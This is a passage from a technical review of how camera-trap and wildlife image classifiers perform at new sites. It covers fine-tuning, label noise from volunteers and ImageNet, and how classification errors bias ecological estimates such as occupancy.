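MegaDetector's task is similarly coarse, since it detects animals, people and vehicles but does not identify species. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a review of 201 studies, describes several tests of MegaDetector in places it had not been adapted to. In three regions of Bavaria, version 4.1 was 96.0% accurate on animals, and its daily detections correlated almost perfectly with manual ones (r = 0.996). In semi-arid heathland, MegaDetector had 99% precision and 98% recall, while a model trained at one temperate forest did no better than chance at the same sites.

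MegaDetector is much less reliable when animals are small in the frame or of unfamiliar kinds. On Arctic tundra, it was correct on about 95% of motion-triggered images but only 56% to 62% of time-lapse images, which a camera takes at fixed intervals whether or not an animal is near. It needed an animal to be at least 60 pixels in size, while people could spot one at 4 pixels. On time-lapse images of lake birds, its recall was 55%, and only 2.5% of its detections were correct. The researchers rejected the automated workflow and screened every image by hand. In the Everglades, it detected snakes in 17% of the images that contained them.

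Tests of MegaDetector's current version, the sixth, gave similar results on ordinary mammals and birds. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, found that it located about 97% of the animals in a set of British images, against 84% for a detector fine-tuned for the purpose. In the African test from *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, two models trained only on regional images to find and name animals in one step found no animal in about a quarter of the images, while MegaDetector missed very few. Its weakness in Britain was false alarms, which led to animal labels on 848 of the 2,857 images (30%) that human reviewers had marked empty. In a sample of 48 of these labelled images, at least five did show an animal that the reviewers had overlooked.

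Google's SpeciesNet combines MegaDetector with a classifier that has over 2,000 labels and was trained on more than 65 million images. It uses the country where the photo was taken to filter out implausible species. When the species prediction is uncertain, it returns a genus, a family or a broader group such as "mammal". This can help with a species that has no label of its own, since "cat family" may still be correct.

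That caution made SpeciesNet much less useful for naming species in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. It found an animal in 97.7% of images but gave a species in only 57%. Those species labels were right 93.6% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 53%. In another 32% of images it gave a correct but coarser label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. Such labels could help a survey team sort images for review, but they would be too coarse for a ranger waiting for an alert about buffalo. SpeciesNet also got some coarser labels wrong, for example by assigning African antelopes to the deer family. In Malawian woodland its species accuracy was only 34%.

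DeepFaune, a classifier for European wildlife, relies on images from more than 50 French partner organisations. Version 1.5.0, released in September 2026, uses DINOv3, the successor to the pretrained model DINOv2. DeepFaune has a fixed list of classes and labels an image "undefined" when its confidence falls below a threshold. The list has one class for all squirrels and none for muntjac, a small deer introduced to Britain. On the British images, DeepFaune was 91.4% accurate when Fergus scored it at the level of detail of its own classes. It can still name species that don't live wild in Britain, as it did in two difficult images, which it labelled as a raccoon and a chamois.

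These comparisons are not fully independent, because Fergus develops competing regional models. Fergus ran SpeciesNet and DeepFaune with their official code but did not tune their settings for the new data. SpeciesNet would have scored higher if its training data included any of the African test images, and nobody checked whether it did.

### From the Serengeti to the American Southwest

Moving a model to another continent changes both the scenery and most of the species. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained several models on images from the Serengeti and tested them on the Caltech images from the American Southwest. One model, which added a small trainable adapter to CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, was 84.8% accurate on Serengeti images and 16.2% accurate on one of the two American test sets.

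Much of this drop came from training the adapter on Serengeti images. CLIP without the adapter scored 34.7% on the same American images, more than twice the score with it. The adapter had improved CLIP on Serengeti images but weakened its more general abilities. The two datasets also have different classes, 46 in the Serengeti and 16 in America, so the 69-point drop reflects a change of both task and place.

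Santamaria and colleagues tried to make the model depend less on local appearance by adding text. ChatGPT wrote several short descriptions of each species, and an encoder turned them into an average embedding for the class. A second model, LLaVA, wrote a description of the animal in each photograph. WildIng then scored each class as follows:

score = α × similarity(photograph, class text) + (1 − α) × similarity(photograph's description, class text)

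Setting α to 0.5 gives the photograph and its description equal weight. The description is included because a phrase such as "a spotted cat with a short tail" stays the same when the background changes from savanna to desert. Users can add a class by supplying only a description of it, so the model can name species absent from its training images.

| Accuracy on American images | First test set | Second test set |
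|---|---|---|
| CLIP with adapter, trained on Serengeti | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| CLIP, no camera-trap training | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| Long-CLIP, no camera-trap training | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| WildIng, trained on Serengeti | 50.1% | 40.0% |
| WildCLIP, trained on American images | 91.7% | 84.5% |

WildIng recovered a good deal of accuracy compared with the adapter, but a fairer comparison is with Long-CLIP, the pretrained model it is built on. WildIng improved on Long-CLIP by 7.7 and 2.4 points on the two test sets. These gains depended heavily on which language model wrote the descriptions. With text from three other language models, accuracy on the first test set was below 30%. Training on local images helped far more. WildCLIP, another version of CLIP, was 84.5% accurate on the second test set after training on about 12,000 American images, none of which came from the cameras in that set.

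When a camera-trap model is moved to a new region, the appearance of the animals may matter more than the scenery. Alsini describes a test on videos of deer and pigs from Guam, a tropical island. A model trained in a temperate region, on animals that included roe deer and wild boar, was 78% to 84% accurate. A model trained in Africa, with tropical backgrounds, was 39% to 67% accurate. The test compared two existing models that also differ in other ways, but it suggests that a developer choosing a model for a new continent should look for training data with similar animals before similar vegetation.

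### Fine-tuning on local images

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already recognises animals and adapts it to the local species. The early layers of such a model turn a photograph into an embedding z, and the final layer computes a score for each class k:

score(k) = w(k) · z + b(k)

The weights w(k) and the offset b(k) determine which embeddings count as class k. The developer can replace the final layer with one for the local species and train only that layer, which leaves the embeddings unchanged. If these embeddings do not separate the new species well, the developer can also train some earlier layers, usually in small steps so that the model keeps its general abilities.

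Clarfeld, Gieder and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaune New England*, retrained only the final layer of DeepFaune, a European model, for 24 classes from northeastern North America. They ran the original model on 20 images of each American class to find the most similar European class, and used that class's weights as a starting point. White-tailed deer started with the weights for roe deer, and skunks with those for badgers. After one pass through the training data, validation accuracy was already above 94%. Embeddings learned largely from European animals therefore separated the American ones well.

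The finished model was 97% accurate at camera locations that had supplied no training images, despite some noisy training labels. Most of those locations belonged to the same projects as the training locations, so the test is weaker evidence of how the model would perform in a new project with different equipment. The test also used only animals that MegaDetector had found with at least 75% confidence, which leaves out many of the hardest images. The team excluded any class with fewer than 3,000 candidate images, including mink, otter and beaver. The model has no correct label for these species and may, for example, label a mink as a fisher. Its accuracy would therefore be much lower than 97% in a project that monitors wetlands.

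Fergus's UK study fine-tuned a model on 42,719 cropped images of 28 British classes and tested it on images from a separate project, the citizen-science archive MammalWeb. Fergus first trained a new final layer, then trained it together with the last four of the network's 24 main blocks. Fergus checked the test labels by hand. About 5% of the candidate test images were exact copies of images in the training archive. Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy, leaving 20,212 images, and also reported results for 1,850 images from contributors with no known overlap.

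| Accuracy on British images | Exact species | At DeepFaune's level of detail | Same, contributors with no known overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |
| DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2, fine-tuned from DeepFaune 1.4 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3, fine-tuned from DeepFaune 1.5.0 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Fine-tuning gave the model more specific labels, but did not make it better at telling animals apart at DeepFaune's own level of detail. The UK models led by more than 30 points on exact species, mainly because DeepFaune has no separate labels for many British species. When broader labels counted as correct, such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel, DeepFaune was slightly ahead on the full test set. The difference from version 1.3 was only 0.8 points and could easily have gone the other way with a different set of contributors.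 Fine-tuning would help a lot in projects that need species names, but might not help in those that need only broader groups.

The amount of local data mattered surprisingly little. Macro F1 at DeepFaune's level of detail was 0.838 with a tenth of the training images, about 150 per class on average, and 0.839 with all of them. Schneider and colleagues had advised collecting at least 1,000 images per species, but they worked with older networks pretrained on general photographs. DeepFaune had already learned to recognise many European animals, so it mainly had to learn from the British images which names to use. Fergus did not test smaller fractions, and the result is weak evidence about very rare species.

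Some of the new species labels also caused errors. The first UK model labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species in its training data but not in the test images. It also labelled 91 images as muntjac, all incorrectly. These errors probably reflect the loss of precision that label shift causes when a class becomes rare. A user who knows that a species does not occur locally can remove it from the model's possible answers. Starting from the newer DeepFaune reduced the fallow deer errors to 126 but increased the false muntjac labels to 242.

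A model can also misclassify a rare species without much effect on its overall score. At its training sites, the UK model distinguished red from grey squirrels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99. The MammalWeb test had only three images of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and both UK models labelled all three as grey. Three images are too few to estimate accuracy, but anyone using the model to control a trap that kills or sterilises grey squirrels should not rely on the score from the training sites.

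The best evidence for starting from a global model comes from a study in the Australian Wet Tropics that Alsini summarises. Researchers fine-tuned a global classifier on 15 local species and tested it in areas that had supplied no training images. Macro F1 was 0.964 in the training areas and 0.909 in the new ones. A model trained from scratch on the local images averaged 0.839 in the new areas, but its scores varied widely between training runs (a spread of 0.171). The main advantage of starting from a global model may therefore be more dependable results. The unmodified global model scored 0.133, but this figure is not comparable because the model could choose from its full list of labels instead of 15.

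Other studies in the review recovered large losses in accuracy by retraining on modest amounts of local data. A system for identifying bats in winter roosts was 97% to 98% accurate at new sites where the cameras were placed as in training, less than three metres away and at a moderate angle. At unusual placements, accuracy fell to between 18% and 91%. After the team labelled 500 examples from those sites and retrained the detector, it was at least 95.5% accurate at all six new sites. Retraining on 3,276 images raised the accuracy of a classifier for small Arctic mammals from 82% to 95% in new areas. In both cases, the researchers needed to know that the model was failing before they could choose what to label.

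### Snails that differ from spring to spring

Fine-tuning is most necessary where a species looks different from place to place. This is called concept shift, and cropping images or removing backgrounds does not correct it. The freshwater snails of the genus *Radomaniola*, which live in the Balkans and are two to four millimetres long, are an extreme case, because two populations of one species can differ as much as two separate species.

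The dataset in *Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age* (Vetter, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) contained 697 specimens of 20 species from 31 sites. Each site had only one species, so any information that identified the site also identified the species. A simple classifier given only coordinates, temperature, elevation and rainfall identified every specimen correctly. The team therefore removed these features, along with image backgrounds and differences in scale and orientation. They kept the shell photographs and measurements, and coarser information such as country and rock type.

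Macro F1 was 0.93 at sites that had supplied training specimens but fell as low as 0.14 at new sites. The correct species was still among the model's three most probable in more than 80% of cases, so the model could narrow the choice for an expert. Retraining with two or three labelled specimens from the new site quickly restored performance.

Two or three labelled examples may be enough here because all the snails at a site belong to the same species, so the model only has to recognise that the other snails look like the labelled ones. An expert who had identified those specimens could infer the species of the rest without a model. A few labels would probably help much less at a site with several similar species.

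### How often researchers test for transfer

Many published studies still do not report results from new sites. Alsini found 201 journal articles from 2020 to August 2026 that applied automated methods to camera-trap images, of which 124 (62%) tested a model beyond its training data. Among these, 61 held out whole sites, 39 used a different dataset, 15 used a later period and nine held out cameras within a site. Of the remaining 77 articles, 61 used only a random split and 16 gave no numerical test of generalisation. The share that tested beyond the training data has not risen since 2020 and is no higher among systems used in the field.

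Where researchers did report such a test, the loss ranged from about six points to nearly seventy. The fine-tuned model from the Wet Tropics had the smallest loss, with macro F1 falling from 0.964 to 0.909, and the CLIP adapter from the WildIng study had the largest, with accuracy falling from 85% to 16%. Macro F1 and accuracy are not on a common scale, so Alsini rightly did not average these losses. They are also extremes from selected cases, so the middle of the range is not an estimate of a typical loss.

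The review is also limited because Alsini screened the articles and extracted the data alone, with help from an AI system in the first sorting, and searched only one database for articles in English. The synthesis leaves out conference papers, whose share of the field's output rose from 30% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. Many new methods appear first at conferences, so the true share of studies that test transfer could be higher or lower than 62%. The review is therefore more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often they occur.

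### Whether a benchmark can certify transfer

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that even a test on outside data cannot establish that a model will work somewhere else. Camera-trap images vary in distance, angle, background and the other species present, and these combine in far more ways than any test set, however large, can cover. They conclude that most current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses.

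One proposal is for authors to publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a score to hold. Another is to build more model preview tools, which let users upload labelled images and see how a model performs on them. This would replace a general benchmark with a test for each intended use.

Their main example from ecology is MLWIC2's poor result in Missouri. But the same model reached 91% in Saskatchewan, and its companion model, which separates empty images from those with animals, also performed well in three distant countries. Other broadly trained systems have succeeded too. A 26-class European classifier described by Alsini was 93.6% accurate on 213,059 images from new sites, and the regional African classifier from the previous section had similar accuracy in desert, savanna and woodland. Results like these are useful evidence for choosing a model, and calling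 nearly all such measures severely misleading goes too far.

Even models that transfer well need a local test. Despite its overall score, the European classifier had a recall of 67% for squirrels and a precision of 69% for wolves, which could matter a great deal to a wolf survey. Another European classifier scored 90% mean average precision at a new site in Germany and 83% at one in Poland, where the images were poorer and the cameras lower. The bat system worked at new sites only if the cameras were placed as they had been in training. A benchmark can show that a model works under a range of conditions, but users still have to check whether their project falls within that range. This would be easier if authors stated those conditions, as O'Shea-Wheller and Murray request.

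### The same cameras two years later

A local test can also go out of date. Alsini describes a model that detected animals at fixed cameras beside watering fountains in Texas. Its sensitivity fell from 87% on images from 2017 to 81% on images from the same sites in 2019, and its specificity fell from 96% to 78%. At these rates, the number of false alarms in 1,000 images without an animal would rise from about 40 to about 220.

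Alsini attributes this kind of decline to changes in the vegetation behind the animals, a risk that Norman and colleagues had warned of for fixed cameras. Retraining when the system detected a change restored both measures to 100% in the reported test. The test does not show how long the improvement would last, since the vegetation continues to change. People running a long project therefore need to label a few images from every season, including some that the model marks as empty, to find out whether it has started to miss animals.

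### From wrong labels to wrong occupancy estimates

Many ecologists use camera traps to estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species occurs. An occupancy model divides the survey into repeated periods, such as weeks, and uses the pattern of detections to estimate how often the species was present but unrecorded. This makes it fairly tolerant of images the classifier misses. If an animal appears in five images in a week and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of recognising it in each, the chance of at least one correct detection is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

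False detections are more dangerous than missed ones because the standard occupancy model treats every detection as proof that the species was there. Suppose a camera takes 200 images at a site where the species is absent, and the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting it in each image. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the model will probably count the site as occupied.

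Thornton and colleagues (2026), whose results Alsini summarises, tested how much such errors matter with current software. They ran MegaDetector and SpeciesNet without human review on about 3.8 million images from 1,227 cameras in three regions. The resulting occupancy estimates differed from those based on expert labels by an average of only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of environmental effects, such as whether a species is more common at higher elevations, agreed in 83% to 94% of comparisons. False-positive rates of up to about 20% had little effect on the estimates, and the larger disagreements mostly involved rare or similar-looking species.

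A study of three desert species had very different results. It used MLWIC2, both as released and after further training on regional images, to label 388,108 images. Accuracy per image was 82% to 96%, but false-positive rates ranged from 10% to 88%. The resulting occupancy estimates ranged from 33% too low to 166% too high. If the true occupancy were 0.30, the estimates would range from 0.20 to 0.80. The automated labels also changed the conclusions about which environmental conditions affected occupancy and whether they raised or lowered it.

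The two results are compatible, because most of the desert study's false-positive rates could lie well above the level that Thornton and colleagues found tolerable. The desert study also used older software. The small average differences in the newer study do not guarantee a good estimate for a rare species. Overestimating occupancy by 0.05 matters little when the true value is 0.50, but doubles it when the true value is 0.05. In a Central African survey of 227 camera stations, occupancy from machine labels matched the expert results for three of four focal species, but the two were uncorrelated for chimpanzees.

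The desert researchers found it safer to have the same software remove empty images and have people identify the animals in the rest. This saved 97.7% of the labour and gave occupancy estimates that matched those from two rounds of human review. It works because the model does only the coarse task, which transfers well, and people identify the species, where a false detection does the most damage.

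## Volunteer, expert and web labels for animal images

The camera-trap models in the last two sections learned from human-labelled images and were scored against other human labels. Many projects get these labels from volunteers, who look at images on a website and pick a species from a list. Several volunteers see each image, and the project accepts a label if enough of them agree. Requiring more agreement removes wrong labels, but it also removes many images of distant, blurred or half-hidden animals, the kind of image a model will have to classify at any new site.

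### Twelve votes per image in Kenya

Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, measured how the level of agreement required among volunteers affects a classifier. Most of their results come from images taken in Laikipia County, Kenya, which 8,290 volunteers labelled through the Zooniverse website. The team kept the 17 most common classes, most of them single species, and used the first 12 votes on each image. They tested on 10,260 images that an expert had labelled. Another 118,736 had only volunteer labels and were available for training.

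The team built three training sets of 700 images per class, accepting labels at 100%, 90% or 66% agreement. For an image with 12 votes, these thresholds require all 12, at least 11 or at least eight votes for the same species. The team then trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each set, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet.

To measure how hard each test image was for people, the team calculated the Shannon entropy of its votes:

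H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of votes for species i. If nine volunteers choose impala and three choose gazelle, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits.

| Votes | Entropy | Strictest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 100% |
| 11, 1 | 0.41 | 90% |
| 9, 3 | 0.81 | 66% |
| 6, 6 | 1.00 | none |
| 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.58 | 66% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1.58 | none |

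Entropy and the agreement threshold measure different things. Eight votes for one species and one vote for each of four others give the same entropy as a three-way tie, although only the first image has a clear winner. Entropy also measures disagreement among volunteers, so it misses errors they all make. If all 12 volunteers mistake a Grévy's zebra for the more common plains zebra, the entropy is zero and the wrong label passes the strictest threshold.

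Every network did worse on images with higher entropy, but the networks trained at 66% agreement lost the least accuracy. Pretraining raised accuracy throughout and increased the benefit of looser agreement. The pretrained 66% networks were slightly ahead even on the easiest images, while those without pretraining pulled ahead only from the third of five difficulty groups upwards. The team repeated the experiment with 16 species from Snapshot Serengeti, a volunteer project in Tanzania, and found smaller differences in the same direction.

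The clearest gain was for the helmeted guineafowl, the species that volunteers most often got wrong. Buffalo and warthog also improved clearly. A few species did better with strict labels, including elephants in the Kenyan networks without pretraining. The results for the hardest images are uncertain because there are only 92 of them, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

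### Clean labels or representative ones

A made-up example shows why a stricter rule for accepting labels can make a model worse. Suppose a project has 800 clear images, of which volunteers mislabel 1%, and 200 hard ones, of which they mislabel 15%. In total, 38 labels are wrong, or 3.8%. If the project keeps only the images on which all volunteers agree, it might be left with 720 clear images, four of them mislabelled, and 30 hard ones, one of them mislabelled. The error rate falls to 0.7%, but the share of hard images falls from 20% to 4%. The rule removes 33 wrong labels, but it also removes 141 correctly labelled hard images that the model could have learned from.

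Strict filtering for label agreement creates a covariate shift, because the training images are easier than the ones the model will have to classify. It also changes the class frequencies, because labelers agree less often on some species than on others. In the Kenyan data, only 351 images of helmeted guineafowl had full agreement.

The right amount of filtering depends on what the labels are for. The Kenyan images come from *Multi-Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, which required 66% agreement and also discarded images with a vote entropy above 1 unless an expert had labelled them. An image with eight votes for one species and four votes for four different species would have passed the agreement test but failed the entropy test. Such strict filtering makes sense in a study of where animals live, because each wrong label becomes a false record. A classifier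 can tolerate some wrong labels because it learns from thousands of images.

Even the loosest training set left out some of the images the cameras recorded. In the cactus study, volunteers mostly received images in which MegaDetector had found an animal with a probability of at least 0.98. Many of the hardest images probably never reached them, so the experiment cannot show how a network would perform on those images.

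### What the agreement threshold changes

Lowering the threshold adds wrong labels and hard images at the same time, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. In these data, the benefit of the hard images outweighed the harm from the wrong labels. A team could separate the two effects by training on the same hard images twice, once with volunteer labels and once with expert labels. If the expert labels gave much better results, it would be worth paying experts to check disputed images instead of discarding them or accepting the volunteers' answer.

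The strict training set also contained fewer distinct images. Where a class had fewer than 700 images with full agreement, the team repeated some to reach 700. In the strict Kenyan set, 949 of the 11,900 images (8%) were repeats, while the 66% set had none. Half of the guineafowl images were repeats, so part of the gain for that species may come from having twice as many distinct examples. Warthogs, with 441 distinct images, may have improved partly for the same reason. Repeats cannot explain the whole effect, because buffalo had 700 distinct images at every threshold and still improved.

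A further experiment used all the available images without repeats, so the sets now differed in size. The 66% set had roughly 118,000 images and the strict set about 41,000. Looser agreement again gave better results, but having almost three times as many images gave that set a large advantage.

Using all the images also let common species dominate. Impala had 44,622 images in the 66% set. Accuracy generally rose for common species and fell for rare ones, typically by five to ten points. The networks also began to make the volunteers' mistakes. They labelled Grévy's zebras as plains zebras and helmeted guineafowl as vulturine guineafowl, but seldom the reverse. Networks trained on equal numbers confused each pair about as often in either direction.

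Projects that combine human and machine labels, as Sharpe, Hill and colleagues did in *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data* (2025), have a problem when volunteers and the model make the same mistakes. Such projects can send an image to an expert when the two disagree. But if both tend to call a Grévy's zebra a plains zebra, they will agree on the wrong answer and no expert will see the image.

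### From the Serengeti to Kenya

Hockerts and colleagues also tested whether a lower agreement threshold helps a model transfer. A lower threshold keeps more hard images, which might make a network less dependent on typical backgrounds and poses and so should help in a new place. They trained networks on Serengeti images at 100% or 66% agreement, fine-tuned them on Kenyan images and tested them on the expert-labelled Kenyan images. The Serengeti threshold made no consistent difference. For networks already pretrained on ImageNet, the Serengeti images shortened the fine-tuning but did not improve accuracy.

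This is only weak evidence that label agreement does not matter for transfer. The team fine-tuned each network until it classified 97% of its Kenyan training images correctly, which could erase most differences left over from training on Serengeti images. The team could have tested transfer more directly by running the networks on Kenyan images before fine-tuning, because the two datasets share several species, including impala, buffalo and elephant.

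The gains within Kenya are not evidence of transfer either, because the team chose test images by whether an expert had labelled them and did not hold out any cameras. Many test images therefore probably share a background with training images. The networks also classified whole images, shrunk to 300 by 160 pixels. The team expects hard images to help networks that classify images cropped to the animal too, but did not test this.

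### Wrong labels spread evenly across species

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, deliberately introduced errors into carefully checked expert labels. They used 82,300 images from the Maasai Mara in Kenya and 40,308 from the Bardia area of Nepal. They changed between 1% and 50% of the training labels, at the same rate for every species. The wrong label was usually a species that people confuse with the true one on iNaturalist, a website where users post and identify wildlife photographs.

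The team then compared results based on the networks' labels with results based on expert labels for species richness (the number of species at each camera), the response of occupancy to human pressure, and the times of day when each species is active. Estimates of richness and activity remained reliable with up to 10% wrong labels. With more wrong labels, the networks' confidence fell. The team discarded any label with less than 70% confidence, which removed rarer species and made the richness estimates too low.

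Occupancy results depended heavily on the species. With up to 10% of labels wrong, the networks still recovered the finding that elephants and zebras in the Maasai Mara are more likely to occur far from human infrastructure. For the nilgai, an antelope with only 185 training images in Nepal, no network recovered the expert result, even without added errors. For Grant's gazelle, many networks produced a clear response to infrastructure that the expert labels did not support. The team suspects that the networks confused it with Thomson's gazelle, which looks similar and had ten times as many training images.

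Real labelling errors may do more harm than this experiment suggests, because they are concentrated in particular species. The Maasai Mara training set had 53,102 images, 543 of them of Grant's gazelles. At a uniform error rate of 10%, about 54 of those 543 would be mislabelled. If labellers instead mistook 300 Grant's gazelles for Thomson's and made no other errors, only 0.6% of all labels would be wrong, less than in the mildest version of the experiment. But 55% of the Grant's gazelles would be mislabelled, so even an ideal classifier trained on those labels would classify Grant's gazelles as Thomson's.

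Errors are also more common in some conditions than in others. If labellers misidentify a species mostly at night, a network can learn to make the same mistake, and the species will appear more active by day than it is. Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025) warn in *Essential tools but overlooked bias* that low precision and recall, especially for rare or nocturnal species, can substantially bias occupancy models. Bevan and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform errors used in their study don't capture this pattern.

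Uniform errors are in one respect harsher than real ones, because they also mislabel elephants in full view, which volunteers seldom misidentify. The 10% figure could therefore be too high or too low. It also comes from test images taken later by the same cameras, so it may not hold at new sites.

### How often camera-trap labels are wrong

Published error rates for camera-trap labels mostly lie between 1% and 10%, but they measure different kinds of mistake. Beery and colleagues attribute the error of up to 5% in the Caltech data to difficult images and differences in how people annotated them. Clarfeld and colleagues reviewed 500 training images for DeepFaune New England and found five (1%) with an animal label but no animal. Trained interns labelled most of the images from the Northeast and nobody validated their work, so the training data may also contain wrong species labels, which the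 1% does not include.

Snapshot Serengeti's combined volunteer labels are 96.6% accurate for species and 90.0% accurate for the number of animals when compared with expert labels, according to *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017). The volunteers labelled each burst of frames as a whole. To train networks on single frames, the team copied each burst's label to all its frames, including those the animal had already left. The team's combined networks still matched the experts on 94.9% of images, in a test that did not hold out cameras.

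In *Weakly Supervised Faster-RCNN+FPN to classify animals in camera trap images*, Pochelu, Petiton and colleagues (2022) checked 100 random labelled images from Missouri and could see no animal in ten of them. MLWIC2 scored about 60 points lower on this dataset than on familiar data. If the images in that test had a similar error rate, wrong labels could explain at most about ten of those points.

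Volunteers also overlook animals, and a majority vote does not always correct this. *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images* describes how volunteers looked for iguanas on dark rock. With 20 or 30 votes per image, an answer chosen by at least five volunteers was more reliable than the majority answer, probably because people miss a camouflaged iguana more often than they see one that isn't there.

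*A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery* also points to missed animals as the main problem. Volunteers marked 91% as many birds as experts did, and 81% of the marked locations matched. At matching locations, the two groups agreed 99.4% of the time on whether the bird was a crane, a goose or a duck. Detecting whether any animal is present may therefore require a much lower threshold than telling gazelles apart.

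The overall error rate of a set of labels is a poor guide to how much the errors change an ecological result. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) audited 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, collected for a scheme that pays landowners for biodiversity. The paper calculated the Shannon entropy of the species' shares of the records, using natural logarithms, and raised e to that power to get the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. This number was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 with the expert-checked labels, so the errors had inflated diversity by 65%. Labeling errors can make a site look more diverse when they turn records of a common animal, such as cattle, into records of a rare one, such as lions.

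The errors were strongly clustered by camera station, so checking only a few stations could be badly misleading. Lin and colleagues developed a method that chooses which record an expert should check next, based on how uncertain its label is and how much a correction could change the score. One version estimated diversity to within 5% after a median of 250 checks, compared with 500 for records chosen at random. This version depends on a statistical model of the errors, and the method assumes experts are always right. Still, many projects could manage 250 checks, which cover less than 1% of the records.

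### Wild animals in ImageNet

Many camera-trap models start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, whose images came from web searches and labels from members of the public. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check the labels of the wild animals in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images for each of 269 wild-animal classes. The experts judged 12.3% of the 13,450 labels to be wrong, with error rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles.

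Some of the worst errors come from ambiguous names. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means any young fox, and 92% of the images in the kit fox class show young foxes of other species. In the class for the black-footed ferret, a rare nocturnal animal, 48 of the 50 images are wrong, and almost all of those show domestic ferrets indoors. The goldfinch class refers to a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its images are wrong, and most of those show the American goldfinch. These errors are systematic, so collecting more images with the same searches would repeat them.

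The classes themselves also cause problems. The experts found 11.5% of them unclear, and 11.9% overlap with another class. For example, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes although a meerkat is a mongoose, and most animals in the class "tusker" are also African elephants. Even an expert who identifies the animal correctly cannot choose a single correct label for such an image.

A class can also have correct labels and still represent its animals poorly. Every image in the "jay" class shows a jay, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 jay species worldwide. A network trained on these images may not recognise a green jay in Central America. Of the 25 bird species that have their own class, 60% occur in the United States, which has only 8.4% of the world's bird species. In five classes of fish, 62% of the images include people, often holding the catch, so a network could learn to use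 hands as a cue for fish such as sturgeon.

Despite these errors, ImageNet pretraining helped the Kenyan networks more than pretraining on Serengeti images did. Fine-tuning discards the ImageNet class names, and a network that learned the wrong name for a kit fox can still have learned useful features of foxes. The benefit depends on the amount of local data. Norouzzadeh and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining made very little difference when they trained on 284,000 image bursts from the Serengeti.

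ImageNet's wildlife labels have proved difficult to correct. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 ImageNet classes but left out most wild animals that only an expert can tell apart. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found about 12% of the original labels wrong across all classes. Their seven annotators were not wildlife experts and relied on online resources to tell similar species apart. They traced one photograph, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, to a biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder.

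### How wrong test labels distort measured transfer

Wrong test labels can make a model appear to lose accuracy in a new place when it has not. Suppose a model is right on a share a of the images, and a share e of the test labels is wrong for unrelated reasons. If the model's errors rarely match the errors in the labels, then

measured accuracy ≈ a × (1 − e)

Suppose a model is 95% accurate at both the old and the new site. If 2% of the labels are wrong at the old site and 12% at the new one, the model will score about 93% at the old site and 84% at the new one. The apparent nine-point drop comes entirely from the label errors.

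When a model learns errors from its training labels, testing it against labels with the same errors overstates its accuracy. Take 1,000 images from a familiar site, 100 of them of Grévy's zebras. Volunteers label 60 of these as plains zebras, and a model trained on such labels calls all 100 plains zebras but gets everything else right. Its true accuracy is 90%, but its score against the volunteer labels is 96%. If a new site has the same mix of species and expert labels, the model will score 90% there. A developer would see a loss of six points, although the model is equally accurate at both sites. If volunteers with the same habits labelled the new site too, the score would stay at 96%, still six points too high.

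Test labels can also favour one type of model over another. Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet and by 5% to 6% for general-purpose models that handle both images and text. Models trained on ImageNet have probably learned some of its labelling patterns, which helped them when they were tested on the old labels. The new labels also accept any correct object in an image, so the gains don't come only from fixing mistakes.

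Label errors are most common in tests made up of images that models find hard. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) looked at the ImageNet images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. Corrected labels showed that 61% of these images were originally mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object that none of the classifiers could name. A team that collects a model's failures at a new site may therefore be collecting many labelling errors. Hockerts and colleagues reduced this risk by using volunteer votes to decide which images were hard and scoring against expert labels, although experts are also more likely to be wrong on hard images.

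To correct a model's accuracy score, an expert should check the images where the model and the label disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. Checking only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it, because the model already counts as wrong on all of them. It also misses images where the model and the label make the same mistake.

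## Bird classifiers trained on close recordings and used on field recorders

Most bird classifiers learn from recordings labelled with a bird's name but not the times when it sings. A label can therefore be right for the file but wrong for most of its seconds. Ecologists then use these classifiers on audio from field recorders, which is very different from the training recordings.

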